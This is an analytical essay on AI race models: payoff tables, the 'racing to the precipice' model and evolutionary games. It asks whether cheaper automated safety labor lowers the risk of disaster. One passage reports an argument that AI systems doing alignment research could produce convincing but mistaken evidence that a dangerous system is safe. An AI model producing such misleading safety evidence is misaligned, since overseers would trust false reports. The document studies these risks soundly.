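# Whether cheap automated safety research would let AI developers stay safe in a race

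## The race problem and the proposal to make safety cheap

An AI race is a competition among developers, whether companies or states, to be the first to build a very capable AI system. Each developer has to decide how much work to put into safety, which includes alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. This work takes people, computers and time, so a rival that does less of it may finish first, which gives each developer a reason to skimp. If the winning system is badly aligned, the resulting disaster may affect everyone. Researchers have written mathematical models of this situation for about a decade, and in many of them developers take risks that they would all rather avoid.

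AI systems can now do some research themselves, including research on AI safety. One proposal is to let them do most of the safety work, at a small fraction of what human researchers cost, so that developers would no longer have to choose between being careful and being competitive. Developers may skimp on safety because it slows them down. Very cheap AI labor would remove that reason if the delay comes from a shortage of researchers, but it might not if the delay comes from tests that take months to run however many researchers are available.

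Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices, though they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks safety practices are already visibly eroding, and points to the prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, saying that deployment schedules were taking precedence over safety. The resignations suggest that some of the people closest to the work thought companies were putting speed first, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety took less time and money.

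### The alignment tax

What a developer gives up by being careful is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it in its entry *alignment tax* as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost "I incur if I insist on alignment". If there is no tax, according to the entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the developer has to choose between an unaligned system and none.

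Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept it, or arranging for a group of them to accept it together. For example, Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) calls for AI companies to become more willing to spend computing power on safety. Reducing the tax means doing technical work that makes the useful kinds of AI easier to align. Automated safety labor, meaning safety and alignment research that AI systems do in place of people, is an attempt to reduce the tax. In a race, reducing the tax also makes developers more willing to pay it, since their willingness depends on how far behind paying would leave them.

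### What the tax consists of

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, development expenses, and the time it takes to make a newly trained model fit to release. Development expenses cover both researchers' time and computing power. It helps here to separate the two, because automated researchers run on computers and so shift some spending from wages to computing power. The tax then has four parts: labor, computing power, lost performance and delay.

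Leike's figures date from the early 2020s but indicate rough magnitudes. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. He measured lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can switch so easily. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size because the raw models had not been trained to help them.

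Alignment work also causes delay. OpenAI's alignment process for GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, three months were enough for a pretty good model, because the team could reuse much of its data and code. More labor can therefore shorten some of the delay. But the team also had to work in sequence, collecting human comparisons, training a model on them, using that model to train the main one, and then evaluating the result. Leike did not expect the time savings to carry over to much more capable models, because at some point the old techniques stop working on them.

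Cheaper labor can lower the cost of a careful process without removing the delay. For example, two bakeries might both want to open first in the morning, but one lets its dough rise properly while the other skips the second rise. If the careful bakery gets free bakers, its wage bill drops to zero and it may save a few minutes shaping the loaves. The dough still needs an hour to rise, so the careless bakery still opens first. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* calls a product cost-competitive if it is no more expensive than its rivals, and date-competitive if it can be ready sooner than they are, or not much later. Free bakers make the careful bakery more cost-competitive but barely more date-competitive.

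Leike similarly distinguished cost from delay in automated safety research. Suppose the computing for automated alignment work on a new model would cost 1% as much as developing the model. If the AI researchers were themselves subject to a 1,000% alignment tax, they would need eleven times as much computing to do the same work, raising the cost to 11%. A developer could plausibly bear that, provided the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. But if alignment falls behind capabilities, Leike wrote, developers would have to slow down or pause, and that "would be a very difficult coordination problem".

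### Two developers and a payoff table

A race model is a small mathematical game. The modeler lists the developers, the choices open to each (usually how much safety work to do) and the payoffs from every combination of choices, then works out what the developers will choose. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

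Take two developers, A and B, and a prize worth 100 to whichever finishes first. Each can be careful or careless. A careful developer pays 10 for safety labor and never causes a disaster. A careless developer pays nothing, but if it wins there is a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is careful, its safety work slows it down and it wins just 20% of the time. The numbers are invented, and the average payoffs come out like this:

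| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 56 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 56, B gets 10 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A careless developer facing a careful one wins 80% of the time and keeps the prize in 70% of those cases, so its payoff is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. If B is careful, A gets 56 by being careless and 40 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 35 by being careless and 10 by being careful. A does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the cell where both are careless, where each gets 35 and the chance of disaster is 30%. Both would get 40 if both were careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

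If safety labor were free, a careful developer's payoff would rise by 10, to 50 against a careful rival and 20 against a careless one. Carelessness would still give a higher payoff, 56 against a careful rival and 35 against a careless one. The developers would behave as before, because losing the race hurts a careful developer more than paying for safety labor does. The chance of disaster would therefore stay at 30%.

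Suppose instead that the delay is shorter, so that a careful developer beats a careless one 40% of the time. If labor still costs 10, both developers are still careless, but by a small margin. A developer gets 42 from being careless and 40 from being careful if its rival is careful, and 35 and 30 if its rival is careless. If labor costs nothing, being careful gets it 50 against a careful rival and 40 against a careless one. Both are more than it gets from being careless, so both developers are careful at equilibrium. Cheap labor can therefore change the outcome, but in this game it does so only when the remaining delay is fairly small.

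Surviving the race here means that the probability of disaster is low at equilibrium. A cheaper safety program is not enough to ensure this. In the free-labor case with the long delay, a perfect safety program would have cost each developer no money, but each still did better without one.

Models differ on whether the threat of a large enough disaster would make all developers careful. Tan cites a two-developer game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes a stable Nash equilibrium once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's own model starts later, with the race already under way and each developer choosing when to deploy. In that model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, because a developer that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system fails. This result depends on the assumption that the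 loser gets almost nothing, and Tan shows that sharing enough of the prize removes the pressure to deploy recklessly. Without such sharing, fear of catastrophe does little to slow the race, and how much developers give up by being careful matters much more.

### More labor or more time

The best-known early plan to automate safety research came from OpenAI, which set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever in 2023. The team aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and have it solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike discussed the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He remains hopeful, and wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". The reasoning is that developers can already align present systems fairly well, and that a system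 somewhat short of superintelligence could put thousands of researcher-years into the harder problem within a few months.

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same hope as a contest between two feedback loops. Capable AI helps to build more capable AI in the first loop, while AI that people can already use safely helps to make the next generation safe in the second. The aim is for the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers designing and running experiments the most obvious safety work for current AI to do, as distinct from conceptual work such as deciding what to measure. Anthropic has already reported that AI systems acting as researchers developed methods that beat ideas from experienced human researchers on measured alignment failures.

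Cheap safety work can make a race survivable only if rivals also choose to use it. The hopeful view is that they will accept the tax once it is small, and perhaps gain by doing so. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. InstructGPT's popularity fits that account. The account is less convincing for dangers that customers never notice, because a developer earns nothing extra for preventing them.

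The main rival view is that safety work is limited by time, which more labor cannot replace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came to a similar view in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

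Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that if nobody can stop the race, the leading developers that take alignment seriously should agree to pause together and "burn the lead". They would use their head start over less careful rivals to do alignment research, with help from the most advanced AI they can get. A six-month lead then gives them six months for safety work. Cheaper labor lets them do more in that time, but it does not make the lead longer.

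The two views overlap. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so he values extra time only when there is useful work to do with it. Carlsmith wants automation largely because time is short. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he argues that if safety depends on "slow, scarce humans" while AI accelerates everything else, the humans will probably not have enough time. People disagree about how much of the delay in safety work comes from a shortage of researchers, which AI labor would fix, and how much comes from waiting that extra labor can't shorten.

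Christiano now says, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the answer while they are rapidly improving one another. He also expects slowing down at that point to have serious downsides, partly because security at the leading companies is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems they hold back.

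Automated safety research may also be unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even without any intent to sabotage, because their errors may be harder to spot than human ones. A developer that relied on such evidence would count as careful in the payoff table but face the same chance of disaster as a careless one.

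## A lower price of safety in the "racing to the precipice" model

The payoff table gave each developer two choices and fixed the odds of winning in advance. In practice, a developer can do slightly more or less safety work, and its odds depend on how capable its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) included both features in the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later work on AI races often starts from that model. They did not ask what would happen if safety became cheap, but we can answer that question with one small change to their model.

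### How the model works

In the model, n developers, which the paper calls teams, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers everything that makes it fast other than skipping precautions, such as talent and money. Each developer's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each developer then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

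The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, s. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between developers. A developer doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

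Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and e is 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the first developer wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. The second developer gets nothing whether or not there is a disaster. If it cuts its safety level to 0.2, its score rises to 0.4 and it wins. The chance of disaster rises to 80%, but the second developer is better off because it now has a 20% chance of winning safely.

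The upper limit µ determines how tempting it is to give up safety. If µ is 10, two developers differ in capability by 3.3 on average, and one that abandons all safety gains only one point. If µ is 0.1, the average gap is 0.033, and giving up a little safety is enough to overtake almost any rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

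### What the developers choose

The equilibrium depends on what the developers know. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the developers are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

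Now let one developer cut its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it es. The expected gain is εes/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every developer chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

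In the private-information case, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The most capable developer always wins in this equilibrium, so a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)^(n−1), the chance that all the others fall below x. Balancing gain against loss as before gives s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. More capable developers choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, while weaker ones take more risk. The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the winner. It equals 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] otherwise.

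In the public-information case, every developer knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the second-placed developer, ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the second developer can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − ∆. Winning that way is worth about s − ∆ to it, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting is not worthwhile if s is ∆/e or lower, so the leader chooses ∆/e, again up to a maximum of 1. The risk is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e. If µ is larger, the risk is higher than this formula gives by (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n].

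In the model, developers are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard because everyone would be better off without it.

### Making safety ten times cheaper

In every version of the model, a larger µ, meaning that capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ because it depends largely on the technology, but automated safety labor might change it.

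In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Suppose it lowers the score by k units instead, so that the score is c − ks. Here k is the price of safety, the amount of competitive strength a developer gives up for each unit of safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not propose this extension or derive the results below.

Dividing every developer's score by k does not change who comes first, so ranking developers by c − ks is the same as ranking them by c/k − s. This is the original model with capabilities running from 0 to µ/k, and the formulas above still hold with µ/k in place of µ. Dividing k by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying µ by ten. With no information, the risk is 1 − µ/(ken) when k is above µ/(en), and zero otherwise.

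For two developers with e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Price of safety (k) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

This result is much more hopeful than the payoff table's, where free labor changed nothing as long as the delay was long. If nobody knows who is ahead, halving the price of safety removes the risk entirely. Cutting the price tenfold removes most of the risk even in the worst case.

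Enmity, or how much developers mind losing, and the price of safety also multiply each other in the no-information and public-information cases, so making safety ten times cheaper helps as much as cutting enmity to a tenth. The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues study lowers enmity because developers commit in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits, which leaves them less to lose by coming second. Fear of disaster also lowers enmity. A developer that gets nothing if it loses, and thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, has an enmity of only 0.1 on the model's scale. If developers are that afraid, they are already fairly careful, and cheaper safety would make less difference.

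### Why close rivals keep some risk

The public-information column falls much more slowly than the private one. With k = 0.1 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is ten times its margin, so it chooses complete safety whenever it leads by 0.1 or more, which happens in 81% of races. In the other 19%, the margin is smaller and the chance of disaster averages 51%. For example, if the margin is 0.02, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

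If safety slows development only slightly, a developer gains little speed by dropping it, which is enough to catch up only if the developer is slightly behind. Fewer races are therefore close enough for dropping safety to matter. But two developers who know they are exactly matched still choose no safety at all if it slows them by any amount.

With private information, a developer takes risks only if its own capability is low, and it can then win only if its rival's capability is also low. When the price of safety, k, is 0.1, both capabilities must be below 0.2, which happens in 4% of races. Once k is low enough, another tenfold cut lowers the risk about a hundredfold for two developers with private information, but only about tenfold if their capabilities are public.

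I would not rely too much on the result for exact ties, though, because it depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption.

In the model of two rival states, a higher score raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises that chance. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead is decisive. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states quickly become more careful, and below a certain level of decisiveness, public information is safer than private information. When the price k is added to the formula, cheaper safety helps in two ways, because dividing k by ten both multiplies µ by ten and divides decisiveness by ten.

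Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, help show how much luck matters between equals. Their two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. They find that racing dominates near parity. Suppose the two states are exactly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. By their formulas, a state whose rival pauses will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to 8.9. If the speed gained by racing is divided by ten, as it would be at a price of 0.1, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does, even if it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing. A modest amount of luck can therefore remove the danger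 between equals once the price of safety is low, although this model gives states no option riskier than 15%.

### If every developer rents the same researchers

These gains assume that automation lowers k without changing µ. In this model, a higher µ/k makes the developers safer, and µ measures how far apart they are in capability. Improving every developer's capability by the same amount has no effect, because only differences in score decide the race.

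Developers differ today partly because some employ better researchers. If they can all rent similar AI researchers, that difference may shrink, particularly if the same AI labor also speeds capability research. If k falls to 0.1 but µ also falls to 0.5, the risk is 5% with private information and 19% with public information, compared with 1.3% and 9.7% if µ had stayed at 1. If µ falls to 0.1, the risks return to 50%, 67% and 67%, because overtaking a rival has become ten times easier, just as safety has.

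The spread could also widen. A developer with better automated researchers than anyone else might keep them for itself, and its lead would then let it be more careful. The model can't be used to predict whether the spread will narrow or widen, because µ is an input.

Some evidence suggests that the spread is already small. According to United Nations University's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), six developers from the US and China were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks AI models on an Elo scale, as in chess. A model rated 25 points higher should win about 54% of direct comparisons. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%.

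These ratings cover released products, and developers may differ more in their ability to build the next system than in their current products. But anyone can look up the ratings, so developers know a good deal about how close their rivals are. The public-information case, in which a lower price of safety helps least, therefore looks more realistic than the no-information case, in which it helps most.

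### More firms, and money that can go to either side

The price at which risk disappears also depends on the number of developers. With no information, and with e and µ both equal to 1, the risk disappears at a price of 0.5 for two developers, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. With public information and a price of 0.1, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 9.7% to 22%. With private information, the same increase in developers lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak developer could win only if all five were weak.

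Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look more closely at the number of firms. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

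They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in a larger market they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a firm that stays out would suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

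A firm can often use cheap AI labor for either safety or speed. A lower k makes safety cheaper relative to speed, but general-purpose AI researchers are more like extra resources, which each firm can divide as it likes. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms, but raise it once the market is larger than the critical size. So general-purpose AI labor could make a race safer with two firms but more dangerous with many.

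The economists also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. Cheap safety might lower the cost of this commitment, but competitors would still have to believe it.

### A race with no clock

In the 2013 model, each developer makes one choice, and the scores determine who finishes first but not when. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a model can't address coordination over time. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop, and the danger grows as the technology advances. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Knowing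 whether a rival has stopped can therefore make a race safer, whereas in the 2013 model knowing a rival's capability can make it more dangerous.

The 2013 model also ends when the first AI is built. If the loser later launches its own system, that system's safety matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that developers then choose less safety, since each takes on the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. For two developers with no information and e = 1, the price of safety has to fall to a quarter of µ, instead of half, before the risk disappears if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's.

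The model's omission of time matters most for the price of safety, k. A month of researchers' work and a month of waiting for a test to finish both count as lost score, and the tenfold cut in k assumes that AI labor reduces both tenfold. If half of the original k is waiting that extra labor can't shorten, making labor ten times cheaper lowers k from 1 to 0.55 instead of 0.1. For the two developers in the table, the risk is then 9% with no information, 39% with private information and 45% with public information. Even free labor would only lower k to 0.5, and the risk with public information would still be 42%. Evolutionary race models treat the delay as a separate quantity, the speed penalty, which is how much slower a careful developer moves than a careless one.

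## Cost and delay as separate quantities in evolutionary race models

Suppose a careless developer needs 100 days to build a system and a careful one needs 150. The speed penalty s is the ratio of the two, 1.5. If safety staff cost nothing but their work takes just as long, s stays at 1.5. If AI labor removes 40 of the 50 extra days, s falls to 1.1. In the 2013 racing model, both changes lower k, the price of safety, but in an evolutionary model we can change cost and delay separately.

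### How strategies spread

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to study contests between animals. They treated payoffs as fitness, so animals with a more successful strategy left more offspring. In models of companies, imitation replaces reproduction, and strategies that earn more attract more imitators. The modeler starts with a population of developers and finds which strategies spread, without anyone having to work out a Nash equilibrium in advance.

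*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the evolutionary model of an AI race that most later ones extend. Developers from a large population, typically 100, race in pairs. A careful developer needs W rounds to finish. In each round, the two developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and a careful developer pays a cost c for safety work. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who tie share it.

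A careless developer doesn't pay c and finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p_r it has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. If it is careless in only half the rounds, that probability is halved.

Developers can follow one of three strategies. "Always safe" and "always unsafe" developers behave the same way in every round, while a "conditionally safe" developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the better the other is doing. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.

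### Two thresholds in a short race

Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize, spread over the rounds, is much larger than the income from each round. In their main example B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while b is 4 and c is 1. If we ignore the small amounts, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) | 0 |
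| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r)sB/W | (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) |

The s appears in the bottom row because a careless developer collects the prize after W/s rounds instead of W, which makes the prize worth s times as much per round.

Safety is collectively better if two careful developers earn more than two careless ones. This requires B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads also depends on how careful developers do against careless ones. Han and colleagues say that safety spreads if a single careful developer is more likely to take over a careless population than a single careless developer is to take over a careful one. In a large population, this happens if being careful has a higher expected payoff against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless. Comparing the row totals in the table gives the condition B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),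 or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the chance of disaster is between them, developers would earn more if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

Neither formula includes c, the cost of safety, so by these formulas free safety labor changes nothing in a short race unless it also lowers s. Making safety free in the main example lowers the first threshold from 0.338 to 0.325 and the second from 0.775 to 0.766, if we include the small terms the formulas omit and assume that nobody catches careless developers. A careful developer saves 1 per round but still loses a prize worth 100 per round to any careless rival.

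The AI industry has a handful of developers that can think ahead, so it differs a lot from a population of 100 companies copying one another. But the second threshold also describes a single developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a short race, two careless developers are at a Nash equilibrium unless disaster is certain, because a developer that switches to safety gets nothing. Two careful developers are also at equilibrium once p_r reaches 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5. Above that level, they could stay careful if they trusted each other.

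The conditionally safe strategy doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer responds, its careless rival is already ahead (by half a round's work if s is 1.5), and matching the rival's speed isn't enough to catch up.

The first threshold also depends only on the developers' own earnings. With s = 1.5, they earn more on average if they are all careless, even with a 30% chance of disaster, because the prize arrives much sooner. The public would presumably see this differently if the disaster affected everyone.

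### Where the cost of safety matters

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care mostly about what they earn each round, so c becomes important. If nobody catches careless developers, safety is collectively better when p_r > 2c/b. The conditionally safe strategy spreads when p_r > c/b, and the always-safe strategy spreads when p_r > [4c(1 + s) + 2b(s − 1)]/[b(1 + 3s)].

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.64. If AI labor makes safety ten times cheaper without saving any time, they fall to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.23. If safety is free, the first two fall to zero, but the third falls only to 0.18 because a careless developer still takes a larger share of the market in every round.

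Han and colleagues worry about too much caution in long races, since conditionally safe developers can become dominant even when carelessness would bring a higher average payoff. Cheap safety removes most of that problem too, because being careful no longer costs much.

Cheap labor therefore helps most when developers earn most of their income from their current products. When b equals B/W, halfway between the two cases, the threshold at which the always-safe strategy spreads is 0.73, and free labor lowers it to 0.58. A developer is in a short race if it expects the first very capable AI to be worth far more than everything it sells in the meantime, and its decision then depends on s.

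### A smaller speed penalty

If AI labor lowers s from 1.5 to 1.1, the lower short-race threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and the upper one from 0.78 to 0.70. Developers are then careful over a slightly wider range of risks, but the width of the dilemma zone, 2/(3s), also grows from 0.44 to 0.61.

The wider zone doesn't mean that more developers are careless. At a 30% chance of disaster, for example, carelessness spreads whether s is 1.5 or 1.1. Developers earn more on average from carelessness when s is 1.5, but at 1.1 they would earn more if they were all careful. Lowering s therefore gives them more to gain from a common rule, without giving any of them more reason to be careful on their own.

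The second threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.70 because a careless developer wins the whole prize however small its lead. Even that drop comes only from counting payoffs per round. If developers cared about the size of the prize and not how soon it arrived, the threshold would be two thirds for any s above 1. At s = 1, careful and careless developers tie and share the prize, so safety spreads at any risk above zero. Cutting the delay from a year to a day would therefore help little, but eliminating it would solve the problem.

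Adding developers makes safety harder to sustain. With N developers, Han and colleagues find that safety spreads when p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. Reducing s to 1.1 lowers the threshold only to 0.92.

The short-race thresholds don't change if disasters also hurt careful rivals, because a careful developer facing a careless one gets almost nothing even without a disaster. Tan's model gives a similar result for the same reason.

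Helping careful developers go faster has the same effect as lowering s. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies careful developers who speed one another up. If each gains a net speed of g, this strategy can displace carelessness when p_r > 1 − (1 + g)/(3s). With s = 1.5 and g = 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.71. The gain is again modest because the careless developer is still faster.

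Punishment can have a larger effect. If careful developers slow a careless rival enough to stop it, even while losing as much speed themselves, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/s and the dilemma zone disappears. But this stops the race rather than making safety competitive.

The thresholds also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put developers on different networks. The results barely change on a grid where each developer races only its neighbors. If a few developers have far more rivals than the rest, safety spreads in part of the dilemma zone. This improvement mostly disappears when the researchers divide each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, so it depends on well-connected developers earning more by taking part in more races. That advantage seems unlikely among the leading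 AI developers, who all compete with one another.

### When the faster developer can lose

In practice, a developer that is 10% faster doesn't always finish first, because it may choose a worse research direction or its rival may get lucky. The winner may also not get the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing race models mostly assume the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems might coexist.

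Han and colleagues did not derive the results that follow, but they need only one change to the payoffs. Let w be the probability that a careless developer beats a careful one. A careful developer facing a careless rival now gets (1 − w)B/W instead of nothing, and the careless rival gets (1 − p_r)wsB/W. The payoffs between two developers of the same kind stay as they were. Being careful pays better against a rival that is equally likely to be either kind when

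0.5 + (1 − w) > (1 − p_r)s(w + 0.5).

Safety therefore spreads when p_r > 1 − (1.5 − w)/(s(w + 0.5)). If w is 1, this is the original threshold. We can also interpret w as the careless developer's share of the prize, since only average payoffs matter.

A simple choice for w is s/(1 + s), which makes each developer's chance of winning proportional to its speed. A developer that is 1.5 times as fast then wins 60% of the time, and one that is 1.1 times as fast wins 52%. The thresholds become:

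| Speed penalty (s) | Safety is collectively better above | Safety spreads above, if the faster developer always wins | Safety spreads above, if the odds follow speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Under this assumption, cutting s from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 0.13 and shrinks the dilemma zone from 0.12 to 0.04. If the chance of disaster exceeds about 14%, a developer with s = 1.1 does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. The dilemma zone grew in the original model only because the faster developer always won.

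Even a small penalty can do harm. Developers with s = 1.1 would accept a 10% chance of disaster, and s has to fall to about 1.01 before they would reject a 2% chance.

The result also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how decisive a small lead is, and we can do the same here by raising s to a power r, so that w = s^r/(1 + s^r). The last column of the table uses r = 1. With r = 10, a developer that is 10% faster wins 72% of the time, and cutting s from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the threshold from 0.77 to 0.42. This is a much larger improvement than the fall from 0.78 to 0.70 in the original model, but developers would still take very large risks.

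Shared disasters matter again once careful developers have a chance of winning. If a careless developer's disaster also destroys its careful rival's payoff, even when the careful one finished first, the careful developer gains less from winning. When the odds of winning follow speed, this raises the threshold for s = 1.1 from 0.13 to 0.23. The threshold still approaches zero as s approaches 1, so a small enough delay remains much better than a large one.

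### What people do when they fall behind

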